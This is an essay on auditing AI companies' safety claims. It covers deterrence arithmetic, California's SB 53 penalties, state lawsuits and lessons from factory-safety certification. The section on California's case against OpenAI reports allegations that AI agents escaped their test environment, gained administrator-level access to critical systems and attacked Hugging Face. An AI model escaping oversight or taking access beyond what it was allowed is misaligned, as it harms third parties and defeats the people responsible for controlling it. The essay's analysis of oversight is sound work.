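| $1 million | None is high enough |
| $10 million | None is high enough |
| $100 million | Over 50% |
| $1 billion | Over 5% |
| $5 billion, the size of Facebook's 2019 privacy fine | Over 1% |

If a false claim earns a company $50 million, a $1 million fine can't deter it even if exposure is certain, because the company would still be $49 million ahead. For the same reason, an audit that makes exposure more likely deters the claim only if the company would lose enough by being exposed. Suppose an audit raises the chance of exposure from 2% to 10%. If the loss is $1 billion, the expected cost of the claim rises from $20 million to $100 million, and the claim is no longer profitable. If the loss is $1 million, the expected cost rises by only $80,000, and the claim is still profitable.

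Besides any fines, the company may lose customers and staff, and investors may pay less for its shares. These losses could easily exceed any fine, but they depend on people noticing the exposure and caring about it.

The formula also treats a company as a single person calculating gains and losses. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may have left by the time anyone discovers the problem, so the company's future loss hardly deters that manager. Many other people won't lie even when they would gain from it. An auditor can use the formula to identify which claims are tempting to fake, but it isn't evidence that anybody has faked one.

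### What the law charges for a false safety statement

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their framework. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

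Under California law, a company can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, although the company can still rewrite them. The state's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

But the penalty is small. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports a maximum of $1 million. The duty to publish a framework applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in more than $1 million a day. A company could owe more if a court found many separate violations, but outweighing a $50 million gain would take more than 50 violations at the maximum penalty.

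An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. A second analysis for the California Legislature lists this cut among several changes that weakened the bill. By the formula, a $10 million penalty wouldn't have deterred the $50 million claim either. Another change, removing contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection, may matter more because it makes exposure less likely. Contractors were among the people best placed to notice the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for example.

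Consumer-protection law is less specific, but its penalties can be much larger. California's law against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements by businesses, allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Florida's equivalent allows up to $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida filed that suit in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Several other states have brought similar suits. OpenAI responded to the states' suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

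Claims by states can lead to payments far larger than SB 53's fines. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that a large social media company agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 states and other US jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion. That case concerned harm to young users, so it doesn't show what a false statement about safety testing would cost, though companies' lawyers will have noticed the amount.

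### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 could test the legal consequences of such a statement. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of its critical systems.

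California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the state complains that it can't tell because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

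OpenAI rejects the state's account of its conduct. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In an email quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed what OpenAI had done since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

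Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI said about its testing and what it knew at the time. The state's best evidence of deception may be OpenAI's admission after the attack, as reported by NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. Much will also depend on OpenAI's exact words, because "constant oversight" is the state's summary and a court may find that OpenAI promised less.

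The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

If a judge instead counted everyone in California who read a misleading statement, the penalty would pass $50 million after 10,000 readers. The law's deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on what a judge decides to count.

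California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking back profits is fair, but it can't deter a calculating company by itself, because the company would lose only what it gained, and only if it were caught. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which the state has also requested, could cost the company far more if it slowed development.

### When the audit becomes the cover

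A company that wants to look safe can also buy an audit. In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local subcontractor had inspected the factory. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

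In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, in an extortion case. No inspector could have predicted that, but an inspector can push a door to check whether it opens, and people need to get out however a fire starts.

The certificate may have been worse than none, because it gave foreign buyers who might otherwise have sent someone to look at the factory a reason not to. Similarly, a narrow audit of an AI company can discourage customers and regulators from asking further questions.

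In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. It differed from both the Karachi certificate and the White House Accord in what happened after an inspection:

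| | SA8000 certificate in Karachi | Bangladesh Accord | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The factory hires a certifier | A body run jointly by brands and unions | The AI company |
| Who sees the findings | Mainly the factory and the certifier | The public | A committee of the company's board |
| Who pays for repairs | The factory | The factory, but brands must make sure it can afford them | The company |
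| What happens if someone breaks the promise | The factory can lose its certificate | Brands stop buying from the factory; unions can take a brand to binding arbitration | No enforcement mechanism |

In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands that they accused of not doing enough to get factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. That is a small sum for a global brand, but every other brand that had signed the agreement faced the same threat of arbitration.

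AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the unions, which represented the people in danger and had the legal right to act for them. Most people a dangerous model could harm don't belong to an organisation that has a contract with its developer. Governments could fill that role, or large customers could write a right to arbitration into their contracts. The brands also signed only after a disaster had killed more than a thousand people and embarrassed many of the signatories. Experts can also honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a factory owner can't easily dispute a crack in a pillar.

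### Signs an auditor can check

A safety programme that exists mainly for publicity will usually have little power inside the company. An auditor can check for four signs that a programme has some power, though a determined company can fake each of them.

The auditor should check whether the programme could have published a bad result. This means finding out who had the final say over publication when the work began, then comparing the studies the programme started with those it published. If it started 30 and published ten, all flattering, the company should explain what happened to the other 20. A company can fake openness by publishing a few harmless faults, or by giving researchers complete freedom to publish but keeping them away from anything embarrassing. So the auditor should also read some of the unpublished studies and ask which requests for data the company turned down.

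*Has the programme ever delayed a product?* A delay costs the company money, so it is stronger evidence than a statement. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off training its next model by at least six weeks is a good sign if its safeguards were the real reason. But a company could announce a release date it never expected to meet, miss it for ordinary engineering reasons and credit its safety team. The auditor can check internal schedules from before the announcement and whether the product was otherwise ready. A programme that has never delayed a product isn't necessarily weak, because a good safety team may find problems early enough to fix them on time.

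The head of a safety programme should be able to hire people and use computing power without asking the managers whose products the programme examines. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but people outside the team decided whether it got any. A company can fake independence by giving the head of safety a budget on paper while somebody else allocates the computing power, or by setting up a safety committee whose members report to the head of product. The auditor should check what happened the last few times the programme asked for something expensive, and who can dismiss its head.

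*What share of spending does it get?* This is the easiest sign to express as a number and probably the easiest to fake. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and development, of which $200 million goes on safety. It then relabels $600 million of existing work on content filters and instruction-following:

$$\frac{200}{10{,}000} = 2\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{200 + 600}{10{,}000} = 8\%$$

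The share has quadrupled although nobody has done anything differently. To prevent this, the auditor should decide in the first year what counts as safety, and apply any later change to the earlier years too.

Even when a company honestly reports the share of its spending that goes to safety, the figure can be hard to interpret. If safety spending rises from $100 million to $300 million while total spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, the share falls from 10% to 3%. This will alarm people who think the need for safety work grows with the models, while those who think the main problems need a fixed amount of research will be pleased that safety spending tripled.

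The signs that are most expensive to fake deserve the most weight. A company won't stage a six-week delay that costs it $100 million to support a claim worth $50 million, but it can relabel a budget for almost nothing. Because the signs measure a programme's power, a programme could have all four and still not reduce any risk if its staff were working on the wrong problem.

### In defence of caring about reputation

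Concern for its reputation can lead a company to do a lot of good. If customers prefer safer models and can tell which ones are safer, a company can earn back what it spends on safety, and its competitors have to spend more to keep up. Without that reward, a safety team has to compete for money with teams whose work sells. Even a promise made purely for publicity can help the people who have to carry it out, because they can quote it when they ask for staff. Outsiders can also cite it later if the company doesn't keep it.

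All this depends on customers being able to tell real safety work from imitation. If they can't, a company that fakes it has lower costs and the same reputation, and an honest competitor may have to cut its safety work to survive. A trusted audit therefore protects the companies that do the work, so they should want one.

Suspicion has costs of its own, since a company that expects an attack after every admission will admit less. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $20 million in bad publicity and legal trouble, and that there is a 10% chance of somebody else discovering it. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

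$$0.10 \times L > \$20\text{ million}, \quad\text{so}\quad L > \$200\text{ million}.$$

Being caught hiding the incident has to hurt the company at least ten times as much as admitting it. If critics and courts treat admitted and hidden failures alike, a calculating company will stay silent unless it is certain to be caught.

OpenAI has some grounds for complaint. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, including incidents the company had begun reporting voluntarily. Other companies will have seen that incidents they publish can be used in a lawsuit. The state can reply that the public reports left out many of the more than 80 cases. If that is true, OpenAI was already withholding a lot before anyone sued it.

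Regulators could reduce this problem by fining companies much less for failures they report promptly and in full than for failures regulators discover. SB 53 already protects statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This protection weakens deterrence somewhat, because a careless company can claim to have believed what it said, but without it a company's lawyers might advise publishing as little about its risks as the law allows.

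Auditors have reason to be careful with the word "safetywashing", because most readers hear it as an accusation of bad faith even if the auditor defines it without mentioning motive. The finding "the evidence does not support this claim" is easier to defend, and the company can respond by producing better evidence.
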